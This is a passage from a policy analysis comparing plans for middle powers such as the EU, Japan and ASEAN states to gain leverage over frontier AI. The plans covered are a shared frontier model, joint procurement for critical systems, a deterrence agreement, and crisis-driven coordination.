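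The paper counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the available talent, since someone born in France who now works in California would count. The paper also cites five planned European computing centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. That date now looks optimistic, as Brookings reports that the European Commission only invited bids for the centres on 30 July 2026.

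Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks a serious attempt would need about 3 million advanced chips, roughly six times as many as those five centres would have. Leicht puts the whole project at around $500 billion over four years and stresses that the figures are rough:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit domestic opposition, such as help with energy bills | $80 billion |
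| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

The EU, Canada and Australia would start the project and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join. A company would do the technical work, and a senior official from each country would handle relations with that country's government. Members would commit most of their money in advance so that none could easily take it back. Leicht thinks the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if things went well.

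The coalition would still need American chips and, at first, American AI agents to write its code. If Washington blocked the chips, members would withhold the machines and materials that American chipmakers need. Leicht hopes that Nvidia would then lobby for the project, but calls this a highly risky bet. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht says that the United States could also retaliate with tariffs or by cutting intelligence cooperation, and that a clever AI policy would not solve this.

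A piece on the OECD website addresses the problem of cost by citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which it says came close to matching leading models while spending less. Leicht objects that the low published figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, and leave out experiments, later training and the AI agents that do much of a developer's work.

Leicht also rejects building a cheaper model a few months behind the best ones, arguing that if the United States withholds its best AI, a second-best model will not protect anyone, and if it doesn't, countries can buy American models. This seems too strict, since a slightly weaker model would have helped a hospital that suddenly lost access to Fable in June, and Leicht accepts that such models have uses. But such a model would not give middle powers equal standing with the United States, which is the purpose of the larger project. Leicht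 does not expect treasuries to pay for that project, and tells Reed that each six-month delay adds about $100 billion to the cost.

A shared frontier model might increase the risks that the deterrence agreement is meant to prevent, by adding another competitor to the AI race. The two plans draw on many of the same countries, but members could not pursue both for long, because the agreement would eventually have to restrict the research that the shared company was set up to do.

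### Shared control in critical uses

Brookings proposes a more limited plan, which it calls modular sovereignty. Middle powers would share expensive work such as large training runs and testing, and each country would control how it used the results. They would focus on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other services where it matters who operates a system and under whose laws.

The arrangement would depend on joint purchasing. Governments would make binding commitments to buy from one another's suppliers, so a Japanese maker of hospital robots, for example, could count on European customers before it built a factory. The buyers could set common requirements for safety and for moving their data to another supplier. This would give them direct leverage over developers that wanted the contracts, but hardly any over how a superpower trains its most powerful models.

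Japan has made a start with Noetra, a project to build AI for robots and industry that 44 companies and organisations have invested in. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will still be exposed to American export controls. China is a strong competitor, having installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings recommends competing on security and reliability instead of price.

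Brookings expects this plan to be expensive too, at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding would supply only tens of billions. However, governments could begin with one kind of system, such as software for water plants, and stop if it failed. Completing part of this plan would be much more useful than completing part of a frontier model.

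### Comparing the four plans

| Plan | Leverage | Main cost to members | What they need at home first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence agreement | Trade and chip supplies against both superpowers; developers lose members' markets | Lost trade and AI services, retaliation, possibly armed conflict | Export controls, chip records and inspectors |
| Market conditions | Strongest over developers that need the market; weaker over governments and downloadable Chinese models | Delayed or withdrawn products, US retaliation | A law that applies to developers, and staff who can test models |
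| Shared frontier model | Little until it works; chip supplies must protect it meanwhile | About $500 billion over four years | Public money, energy, data centres and political support |
| Shared control in critical uses | Contracts with developers; little over either superpower's frontier research | Several hundred billion dollars, though it can start small | Buyers who can write and check technical requirements |

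Few middle powers meet these conditions yet. For most of them, an office that can test a model and check a contract would be a sensible first step towards market conditions or shared control.

### Leicht's case against constraining development

In a January 2026 essay, Leicht criticizes AI safety groups that try to use middle powers to influence American and Chinese developers, arguing that this no longer works. If a European rule became a real burden, a company could ask the US government to intervene, and Europe has too much at stake elsewhere to resist. The UN cannot impose limits on AI that a major power opposes.

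The timing is also worse than it was for the EU's data protection law, which took hold partly because officials worked out the details before many politicians were paying attention. AI is now too prominent for that. Governments regard it as strategically important, and the United States watches closely for foreign rules that affect its companies.

Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. In the United States, it lets opponents present AI safety as foreign interference, which makes treaties harder to negotiate. In middle powers, it requires governments to use scarce bargaining power for a global benefit when they have urgent problems of their own. Safety advocates then lose influence over the things those governments could do well.

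Leicht would prefer them to work on how countries use AI and withstand its effects. Criminals may target middle powers early because their governments are slow to build defences. AI could also move income from local workers to American companies that their governments cannot tax. Countries that feel threatened may start conflicts, or use their place in the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development, at ruinous cost to their own economies. Leicht counts helping middle powers plan for these problems as safety work too.

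The economic side of this advice is older. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advised middle powers to buy enough computing power to run important models rather than compete to build them. The paper also recommends that they strengthen industries that AI will need, such as robotics or advanced manufacturing, and trade these for access and protection. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

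Events since January have supported part of the critique. The June order cut off even Britain, almost by accident. But the EU has begun to use its powers over general-purpose models. So far it has only asked companies questions, so Leicht's prediction that it would back down over anything expensive has not yet been tested.

Schwab and colleagues agree that individual middle powers cannot write binding treaties that restrain frontier developers, but they think these countries can still build the systems that make such treaties work. This reply is convincing for incident reporting and testing, which would be useful even without a treaty, but less convincing for the deterrence agreement.

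Development and use are also harder to separate than the critique requires. If Malaysia's central bank allowed banks to buy only chatbots that refuse fraudulent requests in Malay, it would be regulating use, but a developer might retrain its model for everyone to win those customers. Leicht would count that as influencing development, but it would be hard to argue that Malaysia had sacrificed its national interest.

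Leicht's plan also depends on American goodwill. In the introduction to the interview, Reed concedes that the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to rebuild the industries it now needs from its allies. A country that had become good at using American AI would be richer but could still lose access to it suddenly.

### Does coordination have to wait for a crisis?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that better summits or principles can produce binding global rules under present conditions. The United States sees no reason to restrict its industry by treaty, and China cannot accept outside access to the inner workings of its models. Middle powers want access to AI more than they want to regulate it. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. Britain gave its institute £100 million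 over two years, which is less than a major AI company spends in a week, according to the paper.

They expect rapid progress only when inaction becomes too harmful, probably after a disaster such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system. The Chernobyl accident led to international agreements on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. A crisis does not guarantee good rules, as the disjointed response to COVID-19 showed. Good rules are more likely when governments already have institutions and experts to build on.

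Some proponents of a middle-power coalition want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties they could adopt quickly, agreeing on red lines, and giving safety institutes formal powers to use in an emergency. They also recommend confidential channels between rival governments and ways to shut down models.

ASEAN's disaster agreement, which followed the 2004 tsunami, fits this pattern. But the relief centre opened only years later, so a crisis can produce a signed agreement much faster than a working institution. ASEAN's cybersecurity team came out of years of ordinary cooperation. The EU also passed binding AI rules without a disaster, but it already had a parliament and courts, which no global coalition has.

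A frightening demonstration may be enough to make governments act. Three months after the paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, Chatham House argued that the reaction to Mythos had created a rare opportunity for international policy on AI and cybersecurity, before any catastrophe. Middle powers could use it to strengthen the International Network for emergencies and set up joint response teams. The Call for Control and the Paris Call followed later that year, which suggests that the opportunity was real. Both are voluntary, so they do not disprove the claim about binding rules.

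The proposal for a deterrence agreement gives a more basic reason not to wait for a crisis, which is that one involving superintelligence might leave nobody able to respond, or make one country too powerful for the others to restrain. Preparing for a smaller disaster would still be useful, because the same inspectors and communication channels would help prevent a larger one.

### Where Southeast Asia would fit

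Southeast Asian countries play little part in these plans. Leicht's proposed founders and guywj's list of countries with valuable chip supplies include none of them. Emerson's core group has none either, though Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam appear in a wider table as CPTPP members. If the EU and the CPTPP ever agreed on conditions for selling AI, only those four of ASEAN's eleven members would have a say.

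Singapore has the most specific role. Chatham House suggests that Singapore, Switzerland or Britain could host confidential talks in an AI cyber crisis. Leicht's *Roadmap* also names Singapore among the countries with valuable data to offer.

The deterrence agreement is the only plan in which the region's population would matter much, but its members would have to restrict AI services from the United States and China unless those countries joined. Southeast Asia depends on both countries' services. If Malaysia signed, it might lose access to the American chatbot in the bank fraud example, while the gang could keep using it from a country that hadn't signed.

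Singapore and the Philippines, the two ASEAN members of Pax Silica, might also have to choose between that group and a new coalition. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would bar Pax Silica members from "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Pax Silica. The immediate target seems to be WAICO, China's AI organisation, which Kazakhstan joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the wording could also cover a middle-power project unconnected to China. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. Jointly testing bank chatbots in Khmer and Malay would be much less likely to prompt a US demand to choose than building a rival frontier model.
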